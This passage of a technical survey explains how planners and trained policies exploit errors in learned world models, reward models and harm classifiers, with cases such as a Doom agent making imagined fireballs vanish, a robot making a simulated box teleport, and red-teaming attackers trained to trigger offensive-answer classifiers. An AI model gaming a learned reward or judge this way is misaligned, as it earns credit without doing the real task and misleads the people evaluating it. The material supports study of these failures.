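Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the probability the model gives to any set of next states. A horizon of $n$ means each step's reward counts $1 - 1/n$ times as much as the previous step's. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in a single step, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.1% allows about 33. The model has to be ten times as accurate for the agent to plan three times as far. This guarantee is for the worst case, so an agent that plans further ahead won't necessarily run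 into a large reversal.

More candidates can also make exploitation worse. By the selection argument, the winner of a larger batch tends to have a larger error, and a search that refines its candidates over many rounds can move away from the data on which its models are accurate.

### The Doom experiment

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a level of the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the level counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average.

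Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame to 64 numbers. The dynamics model learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die in the next frame. The agent was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the parameters that kept it alive longest in the simulator. Unlike in model predictive control, the search finished before the agent entered the real game, where it reacted to each new frame with a fixed policy.

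The score was the number of steps before the dynamics model predicted death. It used no human labels and no learned model of human judgement. The real game records when the player dies, so survival time there serves as the true reward. Any difference between the imagined and real scores therefore comes from the dynamics model, as with the invented apples in the 3D arena.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that the imagined monsters shot no fireballs during some episodes. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching states far from the training data, where the dynamics model is wrong. Their agent also received the model's hidden state, which is the memory the model uses to make its next prediction. They compare this to giving a player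 access to the game engine's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator more random so that it would be harder to exploit. Their dynamics model outputs a mixture of several normal distributions, which can represent different events, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. A temperature setting controls how the simulator samples from this mixture. A temperature of 1 uses the learned probabilities, a lower temperature favours the most likely events, and a higher temperature gives unlikely events more weight. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 episodes of the real game. The table shows the average number of steps survived, with the spread after the ± sign.

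| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. Suppose the dynamics model gives a 5% chance that a monster shoots at some step. The usual way to apply a temperature $\tau$ is to raise each event's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. The chance of a shot then falls to about 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and to less than one in a trillion at 0.1, and rises to about 7% at 1.15.

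This fits what happened at 0.10, where the imagined monsters did not fire, whatever the agent did. Almost any agent would have earned the near-perfect score in the first row, so the score is not evidence of an exploit, and the search did not favor agents that could dodge. The simulator was too easy, which is a separate problem from an agent discovering how to make fireballs vanish.

Randomness also makes deliberate tricks less reliable. A trick that depends on the exact state of the dynamics model has to keep working for the whole episode. If random variation spoils it once in 10,000 steps on average, it has an 81% chance of lasting 2,100 steps, but if the average is once in 1,000 steps, the chance is 12%. Dodging fireballs is less sensitive to such variation, so the evolutionary search is more likely to select it.

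At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the agent scored better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, training became too hard, and the average real score fell by almost a third, although it varied less between episodes. A developer who looked only at the imagined scores would have chosen the lowest temperature, so finding the right one required testing agents in the real game.

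### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a plan changes as the search continues. They tested planners on three published world models that predict compressed features of future images. The planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. It therefore minimises a predicted cost, mainly a distance between features, instead of maximising a predicted reward. Again, no part of the score models human judgement.

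In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan in a conventional simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. A 60-round search ended with a success rate of 28%.

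They take the problems that the plan from at least one round solves, and define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of those problems that the final plan fails. The rate was 52% on Wall. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less.

Tian and colleagues also carried out 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two plans was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20, it was only 44%. The early rounds probably eliminate the clearly bad plans, leaving plans so similar in true cost that the model's errors largely determine which one the search picks.

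Much of the Wall result comes from a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and the success rate rose to 82%. Wall is therefore an unusually bad case, but the fault doesn't explain the 16% adversarial rate on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

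Drawing more candidates per round had a smaller effect than searching for more rounds. With 900 candidates instead of 300, the success rate rose from 39% to 45% on Wall and fell from 64% to 59% on Cube. These results are not good evidence that drawing more candidates helps.

Replanning helped more on Wall than on Cube. On Wall, with each search limited to 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54% of the problems and a second plan raised the total to 88%. On Cube, the success rate was 64% without replanning and 70% with it.

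The type of search also matters, though the evidence conflicts. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance reached in a conventional simulator. In a maze task, this gap grew steadily when the planner followed gradients but hardly appeared with the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans in the maze with the cross-entropy method and the same kind of world model. However, the failures on Wall show that sampling is not safe in general.

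*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found little difference between gradient-based planning and sampling. Every planner overestimated its return, by about 2 points when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 when planning 30. At the longer horizons, the purely gradient-based planner overestimated slightly more than the others. Some overestimation was expected because of how the network that estimates later rewards was trained.

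Robots trained inside video world models exploit them as well. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several comparison runs, the learned policy partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the simulator. Training can then appear to improve a robot while its real success rate falls. The effect was strongest when the policy kept returning to a narrow set of simulated states with high reward. *WoVR* (2026) describes the same danger in world models whose videos look plausible but break the laws of physics.

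### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever its models are unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty, usually as disagreement between several dynamics models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The 2020 method MOPO uses such a penalty for agents that learn only from recorded data.

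*WOMBET* (2026) applies the idea to model predictive control and treats the penalised return as a lower bound on the true return. This is valid if the total penalty on each plan is at least as large as the error in its predicted return. Let $J$ be the true return of a plan, $\hat J$ its predicted return and $U$ its total penalty. If $p$ is the plan with the highest penalised return and $b$ is the truly best plan, then

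$$J(p) \;\ge\; \hat J(p) - U(p) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - U(b) \;\ge\; J(b) - 2U(b)$$

The first and last steps hold because no error exceeds its penalty, and the middle step holds because $p$ has the highest penalised return. The agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best plan, however large the models' errors on other plans. Without a penalty, the loss could be as high as twice the largest error on any plan available to the agent. The penalty does the most harm when the best plan is unlike the models' training data, since the agent may then choose a worse plan that is closer to that data.

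A penalty based on disagreement between models can be too small. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five predictors disagreed, the success rate on Wall rose from 39% to 61%, still well below the 82% that the cross-entropy method achieved with corrected training data. The predictors had presumably all learned much the same error from the faulty positions.

Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, tested an uncertainty penalty on simulated bodies, including a humanoid with hands. Their reward model learns the rewards that the simulator provides, not human judgements. To score a plan of $H$ steps, the agent adds up the predicted rewards and the output of a value network $V$, which estimates the reward that will follow after the plan ends:

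$$\hat Q = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u\, \hat r(\hat s_u, a_u) + \gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Four dynamics models and two value networks give eight estimates for every plan, and the cautious planner maximises

$$\bar Q - \beta\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the eight estimates and $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt 8$. Evers and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, so a plan loses about 3.5 standard deviations of its estimates.

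The agent uses this objective only when it revisits old states to compute new training targets for its policy. It never carries out the plans it makes this way, so no new experience corrects the errors in them. When it acts, it instead maximises an average of return estimates, without the penalty.

On a walking task with the humanoid, Evers and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30. The agent learned best with 10, and 30 was still better than no penalty. Across eight tasks, the penalty tended to help when an episode could end early and did not help otherwise. They found it harmful on some tasks and switched it off wherever episodes could not end early. When a fall ends the episode, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, which may be why overrating a risky movement does so much harm on tasks that can end early.

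Averaging several dynamics models helped even without a penalty. When Evers and colleagues added them to an earlier method, average performance over training on five tasks rose by 10% with two models, 22% with four and 33% with eight. The full method uses four to limit training time. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so a planner gains less by exploiting the errors of any single model.

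In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined reward and reward on simulated dynamics, but also lowered the imagined reward. That reduction is not necessarily a loss, because some of the imagined reward came from errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues instead for planning far ahead without penalties.

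### Plans that look realistic

Penalizing plans for leaving the training data works only if bad plans look unusual. The predicted final states of all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, were as close to the training data as real images are, so a realism constraint on the predicted states would have caught very few. Limiting each action to the range seen in training reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% on Wall but left it at 16% on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

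Tian and colleagues instead check whether the predicted states match the planned actions. A small additional network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It estimates only the sum because many sequences lead from one state to the other. In open space, for example, going left and then forward ends in the same place as going forward and then left. The planner minimises

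$$\hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(m)}\,m(a)$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, and $m$ is the average squared mismatch between the planned sums and the estimated ones. The ratio of standard deviations puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the check. The table shows the success rate of a single plan without replanning, for some of the combinations with high and low adversarial rates. DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM are the three world models. In PushT the agent pushes an object into place.

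| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, maze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

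The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time, but it can make the agent less successful when the search was already finding good plans. The losses in the last two rows are uncertain because they amount to only two and four problems out of 50. Tian and colleagues recommend using the check only for planners with a high adversarial rate. To measure that rate, a developer has to carry out the plan from every round, including plans that fail. This is easy in a conventional simulator but risky with a real machine.

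### Retraining on the exploits

A developer can also correct the dynamics model itself. Agrawal and colleagues took the plans a gradient search found, ran them in a conventional simulator and retrained the model on the results, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. They had more success making small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible, and training the model to predict the original outcome despite those changes. Gradient-based planning with the retrained model matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

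In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned that moving its hand into a lifting pose made the box in the world model teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the world model on recordings of what happened, after which the simulated box no longer teleported. As in ReQueST, the model trains on cases that the search exploited, but the correction comes from a real outcome instead of a person's label, so somebody has to let the robot act on the error first.

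## Searching for failures with a learned failure predictor

The box in the humanoid robot's world model stopped teleporting only after researchers ran the real robot and retrained the model on the results. A tester can make running the agent part of the search from the start. A learned network only suggests where the agent might fail, and the tester runs the agent there to find out whether it does.

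In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) searched for failures with a learned predictor because random testing is slow to find rare ones. Their example is a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident.

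### Predicting failure from the starting conditions

Uesato and colleagues tested two trained agents. One drives a car on randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a simulated humanoid and fails if the humanoid falls over. The starting condition is the shape of the track for the driver and the initial pose for the humanoid.

The failure predictor is a network that takes a starting condition $x$ and outputs $f(x)$, an estimate of the probability that the agent will fail from there. To find a failure, the program draws a batch of random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest $f(x)$ and runs the agent from it. If the agent succeeds, the program repeats the process with a new batch. A prediction takes far less computation than a full run, so the program can check many conditions for each one it runs the agent from.

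This search looks for a minimum, because failure is the agent's worst outcome. ReQueST also searches for unsafe states by minimising reward, but it does so to collect a person's labels for training a reward model. The failure predictor is trained on recorded crashes and falls, so it needs no human labels. The search doesn't need a dynamics model either, because the agent runs in the same simulator that defines the task.

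### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A well-trained agent may fail so rarely, say once in 100,000 runs, that its records give the predictor almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. Those records already existed from the agent's own training, so no extra runs were needed. The predictor is also told how far the agent's training had progressed, so it can learn how the risk changes as the agent improves.

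The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations that also troubled its weaker versions. If a novice driver crashed on most tight bends and an expert only on the tightest, a predictor trained on the novice's crashes would still direct the search to the right tracks. But if the expert drives faster and loses control on a bump that the novice crossed safely, the novice's records contain no sign of the problem.

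Random testing needed 198 times as many runs as the search to find failures in the driving task, and 3,100 times as many in the humanoid task. Random testing sometimes couldn't evaluate the agent properly even with as much computing as the agent's training had used.

The predictor doesn't have to be accurate to save this much. Suppose the agent fails once in 20,000 random runs, and one in 20 of the conditions the search selects causes a failure. The search then finds failures 1,000 times faster than random testing, even though 19 of every 20 selections are false alarms. By the selection argument, the conditions with the highest predicted risk tend to be ones whose risk the predictor overestimates. The tester can identify each false alarm with one run. A failure that the predictor overlooks is more serious, because the search never runs the agent under those conditions and nothing in the results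 shows that the failure is missing.

False alarms waste little only because the suggestions are tested in a simulator, though. With a physical car, every correct suggestion would end in a crash. The result of a simulated run, however, is only as reliable as the simulator's physics.

### An unbiased failure rate from a biased search

A developer deciding whether to release an agent also needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use. The share of failures in the search is far too high, since the program chose conditions where it expected them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ the probability that the search selects it. For $n$ runs, with $c_i = 1$ if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

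$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

A condition that the search selects 500 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use counts for 1/500 of a failure. If $f^*(x)$ is the true probability of failing from $x$, then the average of each term is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f^*(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f^*(x)$$

which is the true failure rate. The predictor affects only $q$, and $q$ cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. The one condition is that $q(x)$ must be above zero wherever a failure can happen. The program must also know $q$, so the sampling has to follow stated probabilities instead of always taking the highest-rated condition.

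For example, suppose that one track in 1,000 has a hairpin bend, and that the car crashes on 20% of those tracks and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. In 1,000 random runs there is an 82% chance of seeing no crash at all. Now let the search choose hairpin tracks half the time. Each of them has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 500 of the 1,000 runs take place on hairpin tracks and about 100 of them end in a crash, so the estimate is

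$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0002$$

The typical error of this estimate is about 10% of its value. Random testing would need roughly 555,000 runs to be as precise.

Uesato and colleagues also show that the estimate is most precise when $q$ selects conditions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f^*(x)}$. Relative to $p(x)$, a condition with a 1% chance of failure then gets a tenth of the weight of one that is certain to fail. Since $f^*$ is unknown, the search uses the predictor's output instead. The square root also reduces the effect of the predictor's errors. If the predictor underestimates a risk by a factor of 10,000, the search undersamples that condition by a factor of only 100.

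### When the predictor gives a real failure almost no weight

Suppose one track in 10,000 also has a dip in the road where the car always crashes, which raises the true failure rate from 0.0002 to 0.0003. The predictor rates these tracks as safe, and the search selects them once in a million runs. Their weight is then 0.0001/0.000001, or 100.

In 1,000 runs, the search has a 99.9% chance of never selecting such a track. The estimate then stays near 0.0002, a third too low, and looks as precise as before. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single crash adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.1, more than 300 times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but nobody repeats a test thousands of times to obtain it.

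*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that the estimate can collapse even when the search finds more failures than before. A tester who sees many crashes may therefore think the search is working well while it misses an entire kind of crash.

One remedy is to reserve part of the testing for conditions drawn at random. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, do this in a similar search for robot failures. They choose demonstrations for training a robot with probability

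$$q(i) = \varepsilon\,p(i) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is a score based on the predicted risk of scene $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the share drawn without regard to risk. No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a crash at the dip would have a weight of about 10 instead of 100.

This keeps a single run from ruining the estimate, but it does little to help find the dip. The random share finds such a track about once in 100,000 runs of the whole search, whereas purely random testing would find one once in 10,000. The guided search is therefore slower than random testing at finding failures the predictor overlooks.

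He and colleagues train their predictor on the current version of the robot's policy rather than on weaker ones, and in two of their five experiments they collect new outcomes after each round of retraining. They therefore don't have to assume that old and new failures resemble each other, but the predictor has fewer failures to learn from as the robot improves. Their complete systems had failure rates 59–67% lower than the original policies in walking and handling tasks, and 8–25% lower in tests of robots that follow instructions from images. Most of these systems also switch between the original and retrained policies according to the predicted risk, so the search accounts for only part of the reductions.

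Reweighting also can't make up for examples that the search never selected. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification task. They compare two training sets, each with 10 examples from unusual regions and 100 from ordinary ones. The first set takes all its unusual examples from one region. The second takes them from ten regions, but takes all its ordinary examples from one. Training on the second set instead of the first raised accuracy from 45.4% to 77.2% on the nine unusual regions missing from the first set, but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.4% to 70.8%. Retraining an agent on the failures that a search finds can likewise make it worse at what it already did well.

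### Language models tested with a harm classifier

A simulator can easily record a crash, but no comparable event shows that a chatbot has said something offensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used a learned classifier to detect offensive answers. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and the classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The classifier was also a language model, trained on human labels for an existing set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

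The classifier flagged the answers to 18,444 of half a million generated questions, or 3.7%. If it wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 are mistakes. The failure predictor made mistakes too, but running the agent removed them from the results. No later step checks the classifier's flags, so its false alarms stay in the count.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning to draw answers with a high predicted probability of offence. If the classifier gives an answer probability $r$, the reward is

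$$-\log(1 - r)$$

The reward is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so the search keeps gaining reward by pushing the classifier closer to certainty. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, the question writer drew a flagged answer more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept repeating one kind of question that worked. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

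This kind of narrowing still occurs with newer training methods. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacking model only for a classifier's yes-or-no verdict. In each of three runs, the model's success rate rose while the variety of its attacks fell to a little over 60% of the starting level. The experiment was small and ended earlier than planned, but it suggests that the narrowing doesn't depend on a reward that keeps growing. As long as repeating a successful attack earns the same reward as finding a new one, training does little to preserve variety.

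Some failures can be checked against the facts. When Perez and colleagues searched for leaked personal data, a simple pattern match found American social security numbers in 1,006 answers, 825 of them distinct. They looked these up in the chatbot's training data and found 32, of which 31 appeared to be fake, leaving one possible leak. Offensive answers had no similar check, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier should only propose candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. They consider missed failures even worse than false alarms.

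They also report that 37 of the 100 phrases most likely to be flagged did not occur in the human-written conversations, and take this as evidence that automated testing finds failures people miss. That is plausible, but the classifier was also trained on those conversations. A flag on an unfamiliar phrase could therefore be a newly found failure or a mistake the classifier made because it had few similar labelled examples, and someone has to read the answers to tell which.

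### How much of the success is the classifier's error

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such mistakes by having people read what the searches found. It ran several published attacks on four open language models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. A judge, a language model trained to score harmfulness, first screened the answers. People then rated only the answers it flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. In a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

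This result makes the judges look worse than they are overall, because one judge had already flagged every answer in the sample. That excluded most plain refusals, which make up most of the output and are easy to recognise. But researchers report flagged answers as successes, so a judge's accuracy matters most on these answers. The human standard was also lenient towards the judges, since it counted instructions as harmful even if they would not have worked, provided the model was trying to comply.

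Attacks that draw many answers and keep the one a judge rates as most harmful benefited especially from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of a false success and 100 attempts have about a 10% chance. After 10,000 attempts, the most that the study allowed, a false success is practically certain even against a language model that never complies. Other attacks feed the judge's verdict back into the search, which can push it directly towards answers that the judge misclassifies. Neither kind of attack is designed to deceive the judge. A search guided only by a learned score, with no pressure to write readable text, can end in gibberish like that found by Zhang and colleagues.

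*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. With a precision of 25%, a reported success rate of 80% would fall to 20%. This corrects only for false alarms. Nobody rated the answers that the first judge had passed as safe, so the number of harmful answers among them is unknown.

Having a person label every answer reveals the failures that a predictor misses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 answers from two language models under attack. One of the researchers labelled all of them and found 48 harmful. They compared eight automated evaluators with these labels. The table shows the results for three learned classifiers and for a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer without such a phrase as a successful attack.

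| Evaluator | Answers flagged | Flagged and labelled harmful | Labelled harmful but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

OpenAI Moderation's overall rate of 5.6% is close to the 4.6% from the human labels because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Most of the answers it flagged were harmless, and it missed most of the harmful ones. These errors still distorted the comparison Wan and colleagues made between the two language models. The human labels showed little difference between them, but OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as clearly more vulnerable than Llama 2, while the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as somewhat more vulnerable.

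Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned weapons, and most of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. A search that relied on it could collect refusals and miss misinformation. The labels come from one person, who could not verify every claim, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. Some disagreements are also about what should count as harm. For example, an absurd fake news story complies with a request for fake news but may not mislead anyone.

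Few researchers make even this comparison. Of the 76 papers on red teaming that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 13 used human annotation.

### Reweighting does not correct the judge

Importance sampling also works for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used it to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare output, by drawing inputs from a narrower distribution and reweighting the results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for most requests, 1,000 reweighted samples gave about the same estimates of harm as 10,000 ordinary ones.

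The weights correct for how the search chose its samples, but not for the judge's errors. In the driving task, $c_i$ recorded whether a collision occurred in the simulator. With a judge, it records the judge's label, which can be wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't correct wrong labels. If a language model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, even a perfect estimate of the flag rate is about 100 times higher than the rate of harmful answers.

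The two errors have different consequences here too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place. People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate the judge's precision. Finding misses requires labeling unflagged answers, few of which are harmful. Perez and colleagues' first search left about 480,000 unflagged answers. If someone read a random 500 of them and found nothing offensive, they could be 95% confident that the share of offensive answers was below 0.6%, but the classifier could still have missed nearly 2,900.

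## Scoring every one-token answer to find a language reward model's extremes

A tester searching for a language model's failures doesn't read most of the possible answers, so they can't know what the search missed. If answers are limited to one token, a program can score every possible answer. Christian and colleagues did this in 2025 with ten open reward models and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

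A language model's vocabulary (the full list of its tokens) contains English words, word fragments, words from other languages, pieces of computer code, emoji, blank space and control tokens, such as a marker for the end of a text. "LOVE", "love" and "love" with a space in front are three separate tokens, so one word can take up several places in a ranking.

After scoring every token, the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens depend only on the reward model. A strange result from gradient search or sampling may instead come from the search method.

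Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, to output a score. Four of the ten started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3.

### The highest and lowest tokens

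One developer made two reward models, one based on Gemma with 2 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 3 billion. The Gemma-based model gives its highest scores to "love" in several spellings, "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy". It also gives a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scores "freedom" highest and also gives high scores to "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience".

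This contrast is less typical than it looks, because eight of the ten models ranked some spelling of "love" first, including four of the six based on Llama.

The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers are words for murder, rape and other violence, along with profanities and slurs. The Llama-based model's are mostly fragments of code, such as ".assertFalse". Both models also give some of their lowest scores to ordinary names for minority groups. In the Llama-based model, only ".assertFalse" scores lower than "homosexuals".

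In all ten models, most tokens have low scores and a few score far above the rest, although the skew is slight in one model. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model, the roughly 85,000 tokens that also occur in Gemma's vocabulary have an average score of −6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.6. "Freedom" is 6.3 standard deviations above that average, while the lowest-scoring token is only 2.6 below it. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average.

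Most of the words in the long upper tail of scores are good answers, so the tail is not a sign of heavy-tailed errors. Christian and colleagues note that the skew may even be appropriate, since tuning a language model depends mainly on telling good answers from very good ones. But the skew makes a search for the minimum less informative. The 22 lowest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based model lie within 0.4 points of one another. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the best of them has only a 59% chance of being preferred to the worst, so their exact order means little.

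### Which extremes are errors

A strange extreme score is an error only if a person would have scored the answer differently. The low score for ".assertFalse" is correct because a fragment of code is a useless answer to the question. The low scores for words about murder are also correct.

The score of "homosexuals", −11.3, is much harder to defend and looks like a false negative. It is about 4.5 points below the average shared token, so the model predicts a 99% chance that a person would prefer an average-scoring token. Many of those tokens are word fragments or code. Naming a group of people is an odd answer to the question, and some people dislike this word, but they would hardly choose a meaningless fragment over it 99 times out of 100.

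Other false negatives are unrelated to identity. "Pathologist" is among the 22 lowest tokens in the small Gemma-based model, and "airlines" and "semesters" are among the 20 lowest in one with 27 billion parameters. These aren't good answers, but the vocabulary contains many worse ones, including slurs and code.

In the clearest false positive, a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters gives its second-highest score to the end-of-text control token, which a user would see as a blank answer. Its top 20 also includes three pieces of code.

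These errors may be weak evidence of how the same model scores a paragraph. Reward models train mainly on full answers, so a single token is out of distribution, and the question is unusual too. A KL penalty would also keep a tuned language model from often producing a high-scoring token that its starting model almost never produces. Single-token errors are best used to suggest what to test in ordinary text.

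### Asking for the worst thing

Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest". Many tokens scored badly for both "best" and "worst", and a few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well for both. If a reward model treated the two words as opposites, one ranking would be roughly the reverse of the other.

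The tokens that score badly on both questions help to explain the scores for minority groups. When Christian and colleagues added each token's scores for "best" and "worst", "Jews" had the lowest total in the small Gemma-based model. Names for Africans, Asians, Hispanics, Germans and white people were also near the bottom. The model therefore seems to penalise naming almost any group, whatever the question. This penalty is right when the question asks for the worst thing ever, because naming a group of people would be an appalling answer, but it produces false negatives when the question asks for the best thing ever.

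Christian and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes from training meant to make language models harmless. If group names appear mostly in answers that labellers rejected, a reward model can learn to give the names themselves low scores. Hate speech classifiers have made the same mistake. The explanation is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it.

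The wording of the question also changes whether the score is more sensitive to differences among positive words or among negative ones. Christian and colleagues measured how steeply the score changed with sentiment, using a list that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to 5. When the question used "greatest", eight of the ten models had a steeper slope among positive words than among negative ones, and when it used "best", nine did. For "worst", the average slope was steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal.

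Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people chose between a holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to pick the first both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Labellers of language-model answers normally say which answer is better, not which is worse, and the paper suggests that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. Testing this would require training one reward model on choices of the better answer and another on choices of the worse, which they did not do.

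### Higher scores for frequent words

Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words scored significantly higher in all ten reward models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". A reward model is supposed to judge whether an answer is good, regardless of how common its words are.

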